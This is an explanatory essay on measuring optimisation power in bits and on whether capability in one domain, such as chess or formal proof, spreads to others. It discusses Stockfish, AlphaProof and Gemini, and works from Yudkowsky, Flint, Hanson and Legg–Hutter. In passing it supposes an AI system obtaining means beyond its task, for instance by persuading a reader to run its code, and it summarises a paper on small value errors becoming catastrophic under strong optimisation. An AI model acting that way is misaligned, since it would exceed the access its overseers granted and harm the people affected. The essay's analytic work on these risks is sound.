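# Optimisation power, general reasoners and narrow tools: whether capability in one domain stays there

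## Narrow tools, general reasoners and the question about them

Optimisation power is a measure of how improbably good an outcome a system can bring about, given some ranking of outcomes. A system can have a great deal of it in a single domain. A chess program reaches winning positions that random moves would almost never reach, but it is useless for anything else. People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued since at least 2008 about how powerful a system can become while staying narrow. The sharpest version of the argument is about whether an AI far better than any human at proving theorems would also be able to pursue goals in the world.

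### Three systems

Stockfish is a free chess engine, a program that analyses chess positions and works out the best move. It takes in a position, in a standard one-line notation, and a few commands, such as the one to start calculating. It outputs statistics while it calculates and then a move, all as text. It has no board, and according to its documentation, separate software has to display the pieces and let people enter moves. The release notes for Stockfish 19, which came out in September 2026, state that the engine prints an error message and shuts down if it receives an invalid position or command. The same notes report a gain of up to 44 points over the previous version on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess, and first place in engine championships. Its training used hundreds of billions of chess positions. Stockfish can directly affect only the text that the chess software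 receives.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind that searches for proofs of mathematical claims. The claims are written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. At each point in a proof, Lean displays what the prover may assume and what it still has to show. AlphaProof's neural network takes in that display as text and outputs a list of promising next steps, known as tactics, and an estimate of how many steps remain. A search procedure tries the tactics in Lean, gets new displays back, and spends most of its effort on the branches that look best. If a tactic splits a goal into two parts, such as "Q and P" into "Q" and "P", both need a proof. Other provers that learn follow much the same pattern, which *Automating Formal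 Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes as expanding candidate steps and backtracking when they fail.

A different program, the core of Lean, checks each step of the finished proof and accepts or rejects the whole. It does not search for proofs, and it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, human experts handled that by translating the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof never received the question paper in English, because it acts on the state of a proof inside Lean.

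Google's Gemini, a general-purpose language model, did two other jobs in the same project. Such a model takes in text on almost any subject and produces text one small fragment (a token) at a time. Hubert and colleagues adapted a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean, which gave AlphaProof some 80 million formal problems to practise on. At the olympiad, several problems required finding an answer before proving it ("find all functions such that..."), and a theorem prover needs a definite claim to start from. The team therefore used the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, with access to the programming language Python, to generate hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones and then tried to prove the rest. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and its successors do far more of the mathematics themselves.

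The effects a language model can have vary more than those of the other two systems. In a plain chat window, it produces text for a person to read. With Python attached, some of that text runs as code, and whoever set up the connection determines what the code can affect.

### What the terms mean

A domain is a class of tasks with its own possible actions, outcomes and standard of success. Board games are examples. In Go, a move places a stone on the board, and the game ends in a win or a loss, while chess also allows draws. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, a player can put captured pieces back on the board. Formal proof is also a domain, where the actions are tactics and success is a proof that the checker accepts.

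Whether a skill has spread to a new domain depends, though, on where the old one ends, which is partly a matter of choice. Mathematics can be treated as one domain or several. AlphaProof's developers gave the 2024 geometry problem to a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, because Lean's main library lacked some of what olympiad geometry needs. After practising on variants of each problem, AlphaProof solved about 76% of past olympiad problems in number theory but only 20% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

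A narrow tool is a system that can act and succeed in only one domain, however strong it is there. Stockfish is one. DeepMind's AlphaZero used a general learning method to produce narrow programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, with no knowledge beyond the rules, and within 24 hours was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. The learning method was the same for all three games, with nearly identical settings. But the team trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, points out that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. In earlier chess programs, the method was narrow too. Human experts had spent decades refining them for chess, and Silver and colleagues note that adapting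 them to another problem would take a lot of human work.

A general reasoner is a system whose methods of solving problems work across many domains, including ones outside its training. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses animals and humans to illustrate the difference between narrow and general ability. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can figure out how to build the other's structure. Humans make an enormous range of things, most of them too new for evolution to have prepared anyone to make them.

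*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* raises the possibility that a general problem-solver is a collection of many narrow ones. On familiar tasks, it could be very hard to tell such a collection from a system with one widely applicable method. The difference should show up on a problem that none of the narrow solvers can handle, which is why the definition has to mention domains outside the system's training.

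Some definitions of generality include more than breadth. The preface to the book *Artificial General Intelligence* contrasts "narrow AI", meaning programs for specific tasks like playing chess or diagnosing diseases, with systems that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones. Beyond this breadth, its definition requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control. It seems better to leave those out, since whether breadth brings autonomy is one of the things in dispute.

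An agent is a system that selects and carries out actions over time to bring about outcomes. Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof an agent, and it fits this definition because it picks one tactic after another to complete a proof. But its only actions are tactics, and a system that is an agent inside Lean may not be one on the internet, so calling a system an agent conveys little without specifying which actions it can take.

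Two forms of training come up often in this subject, and AlphaProof went through both. The first is pretraining on text, in which a network practises predicting the next token across a huge body of writing. AlphaProof's network was pretrained on roughly 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. General-purpose language models pretrain on a much wider mix of text.

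In reinforcement learning, the system makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. AlphaZero played against itself and got +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaProof lost a point for every tactic it used, so a short proof scored better than a long one. Neither system needed a human to mark its work, because the rules of the game or Lean's checker determined whether an attempt had succeeded.

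### Three questions in one

The worry that a powerful capability may not stay confined to its domain contains three separate questions:

1. Does the ability spread? A system that has become strong in one domain may or may not have become better in others.
2. Does the system come to use its ability for ends outside the task people gave it?
3. Does it have the means to act, in the sense that its outputs can reach and change the things that matter to those ends?

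The first is about what a system can do, and the second is about what it is disposed to do. People easily make this distinction about each other. They know that most locksmiths could burgle a house but hardly any do. The third depends a good deal on things outside the system, such as which programs it is connected to and who reads what it writes.

For Stockfish, the answer to all three is no. Its skill at chess gives it none at Go or bookkeeping. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) count the leading chess programs as goal-directed, and there is a good case for doing so. Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* uses the example of Deep Blue, which beat the human world champion in 1997. Someone playing against it would find it much easier to predict that it would win than to predict its moves, so thinking about what the machine aims at is the better way to predict the result. But a chess engine's ends stay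 inside the task because it ranks only chess positions, not fame, electricity or being switched off. Its means stay inside the task too, since all it does is print moves.

The third answer can easily change while the other two stay the same. Someone could connect Stockfish to a brokerage account so that every knight move bought shares and every bishop move sold them. The engine would then have a real means of affecting the world, but it would still have no ability to trade and no goal of trading.

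The answers are different for a general-purpose language model. Its ability is broad. Gemini, for example, could translate mathematics into Lean, propose answers to olympiad problems and write Python. How much of that breadth comes from skills spreading between domains, and how much from training on many domains, is a separate question. The model's means depend on the set-up, so a model with almost none can gain a great many when someone connects it to a company's computers. Its ends remain an open question, because a list of its inputs, outputs and abilities is not enough to determine them. A model that can write a plan for getting rich may have no disposition to carry it out.

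AlphaProof falls between a narrow tool and a general reasoner. It can work in several branches of mathematics, but only in Lean's language. Its training score measured only proofs, and it can act only by applying Lean tactics. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together matched the score of a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none of these points depends on that result.

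The three questions are partly connected. A system with broad enough ability might obtain means it lacked at first, for instance by persuading a reader to run its code. But someone who is sure of the answer to one question still has to argue for their answers to the other two.

### Where the question came from and why it matters

The vocabulary goes back to essays that Yudkowsky published in September and October 2008. *Optimization* describes the power of a mind as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, such as the space of possible car designs or chess games. In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky added that working across domains is part of what separates human intelligence, and natural selection too, from the narrow AI of the time. *Measuring Optimization Power*, the October essay, proposed a way to quantify this power. It reserved the word "intelligence"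 for optimisation that is both efficient and cross-domain, so a high measurement in a single domain was not enough. Muehlhauser and Salamon later used "optimization power" to mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which includes breadth as well as the strength that the term described in the 2008 essays.

The best-known discussion of the mathematical version of the question is a written conversation from September 2021, in which Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about whether an AI could become superhuman at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the real world.

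If great ability can stay narrow, people could have superhuman mathematics or engineering without creating a system able to act on the world at large. A 2015 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford based a strategy on that possibility. It proposed specialised problem-solvers, each superintelligent in its own domain and low-risk, which people could combine into highly capable systems that would still lack what a dangerous agent needs. If ability does not stay narrow, the developers of a theorem prover could end up with a general reasoner while taking only the precautions that a theorem prover seemed to need.

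## Measuring optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure of optimisation power needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better. It also needs a baseline distribution, which gives the probability each outcome would have had if the system had not acted.

### From a ranking to a number

There are three steps:

1. Rank the outcomes and find the place of the one that actually came about.
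2. Add up the baseline probabilities of that outcome and of every outcome that ranks equal or higher. The total is the chance of doing at least this well without the system.
3. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of that chance.

For an outcome *x*, that gives:

OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*)

Optimisation power is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the outcome was half as likely to happen by default. Twenty bits corresponds to roughly a one-in-a-million outcome. The logarithmic scale keeps the numbers manageable, because the chances are often tiny. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

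If all the outcomes are equally likely, counting is enough:

OP(*x*) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as *x* ÷ number of all outcomes)

Suppose a system reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are that good or better, so the chance of doing at least as well at random is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0.

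Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and a theorem prover can choose from 32 tactics at each step. There are 32¹⁰ possible sequences, which is 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion. The ranking has two levels, "proved" and "not proved", and the baseline is choosing tactics at random. If only one sequence works, finding it scores 50 bits. If 1,024 sequences work (2¹⁰), the chance of hitting one at random is 2¹⁰/2⁵⁰, so finding one scores 40 bits, even if the prover outputs exactly the same proof. The score also depends on the ranking. If proofs were ranked by elegance as well, and the prover found the single most elegant of the 1,024, it would score 50 bits again.

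So far, the scores have been for outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post from May 2023, extends the measure to an action by averaging the scores of the outcomes it might lead to, weighted by how likely the action makes them:

OP(*a*) = the sum, over all outcomes *x*, of P(*x* given action *a*) × OP(*x*)

An action that is equally likely to lead to the best or the worst of the eight outcomes scores 1.5 bits on average. The average is useful because a single outcome can be luck. Someone who wins a lottery with odds of one in 16 million scores about 24 bits for that draw, but the expected power of buying a random ticket is close to zero. A low positive average isn't evidence of steering, because every outcome except the worst scores above zero, so picking one of the eight at random averages about 1.1 bits.

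### What the number is for

The number helps with predictions like the one about Deep Blue, whose win was easier to foresee than its moves. If a prover reliably handles 40-bit theorems, someone who could not guess a single tactic can still reasonably expect it to prove the next one of the same kind. Most physical systems do not allow this. Predicting where billiard balls will stop, for example, requires following every collision.

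We can also reason from a result to its likely cause. If random choices would produce a finished proof only once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, the proof is strong evidence that something searched for it. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery with cables made of a flexible, high-temperature superconductor. The finder could conclude that something had optimised the cables for carrying current, without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. The optimiser can also be a mindless process, such as the natural selection that produced rabbits.

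A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* correctly pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Suppose any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and the observed result is worth 10. A result at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts, but it is evidence against an optimiser, because an optimiser would have done far better. To infer whether an optimiser is present, we need to compare how likely the result is with one and without one, and the bits measure only how likely it is without one.

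This measure assumes that the preference ordering is known. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking pattern, anyone can say afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that pattern and achieved 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that a hypothesis about a mind must explain more bits than it takes to state. Describing the pattern as the target takes 30 bits, which is all that the hypothesis then explains. The hypothesis becomes useful when preferences stay the same for longer than it takes to work them out. For example, an observer can use a chess player's first few games to infer that the player wants to win and how good the player is, and then predict the next hundred results.

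Some systems have no usable ranking. Yudkowsky mentions gene variants that beat each other in a circle, A over B, B over C and C over A. A population cycling through these variants is not moving up any ordering. Inferring preferences from scratch can also take a huge amount of computation. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that researcher Vanessa Kosoy's related definition of agency requires finding a maximum over all possible utility functions (numerical scorings of outcomes).

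Yudkowsky never expected people to calculate exact bits for most real problems, and presented the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. *What is optimization power, formally?*, an October 2014 post, argues that the measure amounts to ordinary Bayesian inference applied to a vague idea, and that nobody could use it to track the pace of AI development. One critic replied that optimisation power is a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", if people do not take it too literally.

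### Whose baseline?

The proof's 50 bits were measured against a prover that chose tactics at random. A student who picks the right tactic half the time has a 1/1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the same proof is worth only 10 bits when measured against that student. Yudkowsky thought that people switch baselines like this without noticing. In his view, they take the solutions that are obvious to a human as the starting point, and conclude that a machine that finds only those has no intelligence.

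Some readers think the dependence on a baseline is a flaw in the whole approach. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that the more someone understands a system, the less its results surprise them, so for someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimiser. The reply was that the measure concerns how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, which stays the same even for an observer who knows there is one.

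Another commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort and skill. But if the baseline spreads its probability over every possible state of the world, pressing the first button counts as almost unlimited optimisation power.

A different baseline removes this result. If the buttons are already there and a random press is equally likely to hit either one, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and forcing it to the right setting is worth one bit regardless of the stakes. The commenter anticipated this reply and argued that finding the right baseline is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but putting that into the baseline requires already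 knowing what makes things easy or hard. That seems right, and two people who agree about everything a system did can still give it different scores by using different baselines.

In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C tries to define a closely related quantity, entropy, without reference to an observer. Entropy is usually defined in terms of somebody's probabilities for a system's states, but a machine's capacity to do work should not change when an onlooker's beliefs change. Daniel C therefore uses the length of the shortest program that generates a description of the state, which depends slightly on the choice of computer but not on anyone's beliefs.

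The same post explains that an optimiser must compensate for reducing disorder in one part of the world, which it can do by releasing heat, filling its own memory, or using information it already has about that part. This gives an objective account of the capacity to optimise. It does not replace the 2008 measure, because a state with a short description may still be low on the ranking that measure uses.

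### Power, effort and solved games

Ten well-chosen guesses could score the same 50 bits as trying every sequence in turn. At a million sequences a second, trying all 2⁵⁰ takes about 36 years. Critics have pointed out since 2008 that the formula includes neither time nor the number of trials, so exhaustive search, the crudest method, usually scores highest.

Participants in *How to measure optimisation power*, an online discussion from May 2012, argued over whether this matters. One pointed out that the measure applies to outcomes a system actually achieves. If the proof is due in a year, exhaustive search will almost certainly miss the deadline and score nothing. This method can score a complete system, including its hardware, energy supply and deadline, but an algorithm on paper has no single score because its results after ten minutes of searching differ from its results after ten years.

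The bits also don't measure how hard a problem is. Another participant compared subtraction with a problem in logic. Suppose someone has to find the one number, out of 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, that gives a required total when added to a given number. That scores 100 bits, and a pocket calculator with enough digits could do it. Setting a hundred variables to true or false so that a complicated formula comes out true also scores 100 bits if only one combination works, but it can take a computer an extremely long time.

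Yudkowsky responded to this kind of objection by keeping effort separate from power, because the effort a problem takes depends on who is searching. To account for effort, *Optimization* suggests dividing power by the resources used. Evolution does badly by that standard, since human engineers use far less time and material than a global ecosystem does across millions of species.

A further objection concerned checkers. By 2008 a program could play provably correct checkers from the opening position. A commenter concluded that, on Yudkowsky's reasoning, playing checkers no longer took any optimisation power, because the program followed its solution as automatically as water runs downhill. Others replied that having a solution does not mean that no optimisation power was needed to produce it. The formula supports them, because against a baseline of random moves the program's results were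 as improbable after the game had been solved as before. They only looked less impressive. As Yudkowsky observed about Deep Blue, people tend to credit a program's wins to whoever wrote it, and to count that credit once, although the machine had to search afresh in every game.

A system's total number of bits also grows with use. The probabilities of independent results multiply, so their bits add, and a prover that finds two unrelated 50-bit proofs scores 100 bits without becoming any stronger. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, deals with this on its wiki page *Optimization* by reserving "optimization power" for optimisation per unit of time, just as power in physics is energy per unit of time. In the more common 2008 usage, optimisation power is the number of bits itself.

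### Why utilities make it harder

A ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another. The 2012 discussion began with an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better. Such an AI hardly seems frightening. One reply was that the problem itself leaves little room for improvement. If solutions have values from 0 to 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99, a single bit reaches that level, and a hundred more bits can add no more than 0.01.

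Using a utility function instead is difficult because utilities have no natural unit or zero point. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the gaps between outcomes have a size. But if a set of numbers represents someone's preferences over gambles, so do the same numbers doubled, or with 100 added to each, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. A measure of power should not change with the choice of scale. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reports that an attempt by the researcher Alex Altair, based on how fast expected utility changes, had this problem.

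The post tries to fix it by measuring every utility from the worst outcome upwards. It replaces the chance of doing at least this well with the share of the baseline's expected utility, above that minimum, that comes from outcomes at least this good. Changing the scale then has no effect, but the score can still depend on an outcome that could never have occurred, which a measure of what a system did should not do. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10. Reaching the best one scores −log₂(10/19), or about 0.93 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability raises the score for the same achievement to 1.58 bits. The post says that such an addition can make the score as low as one likes, but on its own definition the score rises towards the ranking-only value.

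Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, approaches bits from the theory of codes. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely things, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter "e". In the best code for a given set of probabilities, something with probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits to describe. Wentworth turns utilities into probabilities, so that better outcomes count as more likely:

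*q*(*x*) = 2^u(*x*) ÷ the sum of 2^u(*y*) over all outcomes *y*

The length of the description of *x* is then a constant minus the utility of *x*, so maximising expected utility means minimising expected description length. For utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the descriptions take about 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits. We can think of someone who wants a house as using a code in which worlds with the house have short descriptions, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

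The expected length is also the sum of two parts, how unpredictable the world is and how far its probabilities are from those in the code. An optimiser can therefore be seen as making the world match a particular model. However, using this length to measure power does not solve the problem of scale. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that each extra bit is an extra unit of utility, so multiplying the utilities by ten multiplies the bits by ten.

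A sequel in August 2023 asked what a good measure would have to be like, and set out six formal requirements:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities have only small effects on the score.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves it unchanged.
- Adding the same number to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
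- If one action gives higher expected utility than another, it scores higher.
- Choosing between two actions by tossing a coin, fair or biased, scores the corresponding average of their scores.

The sequel proves that any measure meeting all six criteria is just expected utility, with zero set at the baseline and some choice of unit. This is disappointing, because the hope was to learn something that expected utility did not already show. The unit could still depend on the baseline and the utilities in some interesting way, so the proof leaves some room for a more informative measure, but not much.

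Yudkowsky's measure fails the first, fourth and fifth requirements. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with even chances of the best and worst outcomes scores higher, at 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is only 2.

The theorist Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the requirement about coin tosses. He proposed defining the power of a helpful action as the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the action does. If the action disturbs the world more than necessary, the excess does not count. With a matching rule for harmful actions, this measure meets the other five requirements.

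A commenter under the first post argued that optimisation is just movement up an ordering, and that only agents that have to choose between gambles need utilities. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, from May 2024, argues instead that the ranking-only definition is quite limiting. The choice of definition makes little difference for a theorem prover whose attempts either succeed or fail, but it matters more for a system that can choose between a small chance of a great success and a large chance of a modest one.

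### Flint's optimising systems

The 2008 measure is based on how improbable a result was, whereas *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) focuses on the process. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so even when disturbed along the way.

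Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.414. Similarly, if someone knocks down a wall on a building site overnight, the builders put it back up in the morning. Billiard balls don't recover from a disturbance in this way, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. Neither does a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push puts it into.

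A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as an optimising system, but only weakly. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system much more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, because changing one sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the top instead. Flint calls this retargetability, meaning that a tiny change can give a system a different target while leaving it as effective as before. The ball and valley alone do not have this property.

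This definition handles some cases that are awkward for the 2008 measure. The researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that a bottle cap keeps water in a small set of states that it would otherwise leave, which would make the cap an optimiser on some definitions. Flint answers that the water starts inside the bottle and stays there. The target set is no smaller than the basin, and a water molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Filan also asked whether a liver is an optimiser for making money, since its owner could not earn any without it. Flint considers the person and the economy together to be an optimising system, and thinks it is often impossible to say which part of such a system does the optimising. A tree, for example, grows towards its full size even after losing branches, but no separate component directs the growth.

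*Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that this leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. This gap matters to anyone who wants to know whether the danger lies in the prover, the proof checker or the people using them. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* says there is still no agreed definition of optimisation. The group is willing to count even the ball in the valley as an optimiser, and uses "agents" for the more interesting kind.

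### Formal work in 2026

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) represent optimising power by a number, *k*. Their optimiser takes a starting distribution over states of the world, a target value for each state, and *k*. When *k* is zero, the distribution does not change. As *k* rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states whose value is close to the highest possible. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by *e* to the power (*k* × the state's value), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

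The paper applies this to a railway junction where two trains can each go straight on or turn, and they crash if both turn. An agent has learned the right values for the three safe states (0.9, 0.7 and 0.4), but it values the crash at 1.0, where humans value it at 0. If all four states start out equally likely, the Boltzmann formula makes the probability of a crash 31% at *k* = 1, 70% at *k* = 10 and over 99.9% at *k* = 100. A mistake about one state in four, which hardly matters when the optimiser is weak, therefore becomes disastrous when it is strong. Cross and colleagues prove more generally that, in finite worlds where humans regard no state as perfect, any tolerance for error that lets the agent be wrong about even one state also allows a catastrophic set of values.

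The dial, *k*, and bits measure different things. If two outcomes are equally likely by default, reaching the better one counts as at most 1 bit, but *k* can rise without limit as the better outcome approaches certainty. For the Boltzmann optimiser, doubling all the target values has the same effect as doubling *k*, so the measure again depends on the scale of those values. The definition also allows an optimiser that goes straight to the best state at any setting above zero. A value of *k* therefore means little unless we know which optimiser it belongs to.

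Two other papers from 2026 use related ideas that are easy to confuse with this one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* has a parameter for optimisation pressure and also counts bits, but its bits measure how much information an agent's stated goal carries about the true goal. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* seeks a measure of a person's power that needs no prior probabilities and gives credit for steering, not luck. The 2008 measure fails the first condition because it is undefined without a baseline. It meets the second only in part, because random choice still gets a positive score even after averaging over outcomes.

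### Bits in one domain and in another

Every number in this section depends on a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, both of which are specific to a domain. The domain also limits how many bits any system can score, because the maximum depends on how unlikely the best outcome was to begin with. In some domains, skill has little effect on the outcome. A commenter in 2008 placed domains on a line from fair roulette, where intelligence doesn't help, through blackjack, where it helps slightly, to chess and Go. A low score at blackjack may therefore be due more to the game than to the player's ability.

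A high score on one problem is also hard to generalise to others. One of the critics in 2012 complained that the measure applies to one problem at a time, while the phrase "optimisation power" suggests a general capability. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on another. Their result covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to exploit. Real problems have a lot of structure in common, so the theorem does not rule out a method that works well on most of the problems people care about. But success on one class does not guarantee success on another without some reason to think the two are alike.

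This is why Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence requires more than a high score in one domain. A prover that scores 50 bits in Lean might also score 50 at chess, or it might be unable to make a legal move.

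## From skill in one domain to skill in many

A chess engine and a general reasoner could have the same optimisation power in bits, because a score covers only one domain. People can often ignore this problem when they judge each other. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains that nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that would have let them learn many other things. A machine may play well using a method that works for nothing else. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed what chess seemed to involve, including planning, several kinds of learning and working out which means serve which ends. Researchers at the time assumed that a program would need these general abilities to play well. Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching an enormous number of positions, and researchers learned little from it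 about how people think.

### Efficiency and the production function

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The first part of the definition is optimisation power, which Deep Blue had. The second is breadth, which lets a human engineer look at a beehive and a beaver dam, then design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also has power and breadth, so Yudkowsky adds efficiency to distinguish human engineering from natural selection.

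The 2008 version of this idea was to divide optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this makes little sense, and that it would be better to use a production function, which describes how output depends on several inputs. A farm's wheat, for example, depends on land, labour and fertiliser, and doubling the fertiliser alone will not double the wheat. With a production function, we can ask how much the output changes when one input increases and the others stay the same. Hanson thought the hard part would be grouping very different tasks and inputs into manageable categories, and deciding which inputs count as the system's intelligence.

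In his reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky agreed that division was naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Blind guessing needs about 2⁴⁰ attempts, or roughly a trillion, to achieve 40 bits, so the first mind could simply be guessing once per operation. Achieving 80 bits by blind guessing would take about a trillion times as many attempts, yet the second mind uses only twice as many operations.

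Yudkowsky settled for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. That is enough to compare human engineers with evolution. He argued that human engineers, given 3.85 billion years and an enormous number of experiments, would produce things far superior to anything in biology.

But Yudkowsky did not think a production function would solve the problem. It needs values for its inputs and outputs, and there is no obvious common unit for the memories a writer draws on and the essay that results. Market prices provide a unit only because people in the market have already judged what things are worth. Data on what employers pay for a high IQ cover only differences between humans, so they can't be used to compare humans with chimpanzees, which, as Yudkowsky's example suggested, nobody would pay to run a hedge fund.

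Yudkowsky also replied that intelligence often breaks up the existing chain of inputs and outputs. A production function for the postal service in 1980 would have included vans, sorting offices and postal workers, but email delivers a message without any of them. Economists can usually take the intermediate steps as given, but a very capable system might skip them. Yudkowsky wanted a definition that gives credit for such shortcuts, and pointed out that taking an opponent's queen off the board by hand is creative when the rules of the game don't apply.

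Hanson's approach works well when the task and the inputs stay fixed, and people who test AI systems now use something close to it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, describes ability as a curve showing the score for each amount of money, time or computation spent. On most tasks, the AI's curve rises quickly and then flattens, while the human's rises slowly at first but keeps rising. Suppose an AI scores 50 points for $10 and 60 points for $10,000, while a human scores 5 and 90 on the same budgets. Which is better depends on the budget. The same AI also scores 5 points per dollar on the small budget but 0.006 on the large one.

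METR uses these curves to calculate the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the AI still does at least as well as a human with the same budget. The horizon has no finite value if the AI outperforms the human at every budget. A single measure of cost-efficiency can also miss a system's new capabilities. There is some evidence that newer models reach scores that were almost impossible for older ones at any price.

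Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, leave efficiency out of the definition of intelligence, treating it as important but separate. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not lead anyone to call it more intelligent than the human. This approach seems better for judging what a system could bring about, as long as it is clear what resources the system would have.

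### Combining scores from several domains

Breadth raises a different problem, because a single measure has to combine results from many domains. Suppose a chess engine and a general reasoner have the following scores, in bits, on one test in each of three domains:

| | Chess | Formal proof | Bookkeeping | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| General reasoner | 30 | 40 | 35 | 105 | 30 |

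The engine has the higher total score, while the reasoner has the higher minimum. Which has the higher weighted average depends on the weights. If chess counts for 20% and the other two domains for 40% each, the engine scores 24 and the reasoner 36. If chess counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, the engine scores 72 and the reasoner 33. If the remaining weight is split equally between proof and bookkeeping, the two tie when chess counts for about 29%.

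The sum also depends on how we divide up the domains. If we treat chess openings, middlegames and endgames as three domains, and the engine scores 120 in each, its sum triples without any change in the engine. The minimum avoids that problem, but if we add a domain in which the general reasoner scores nothing, such as catching a ball, both systems have a minimum of zero.

Scores on AI benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so most ways of combining them produce similar rankings. A strong narrow tool scores well in its own domain but not in others, so the choice of method matters most when we want to distinguish narrow tools from general reasoners.

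### Legg and Hutter: every possible environment

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula, which is a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

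- π is the agent, which is anything that takes in the history so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, so the goal is part of the environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total cannot exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
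- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The result, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence. The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on the universal intelligence measure because simple environments carry the most weight.

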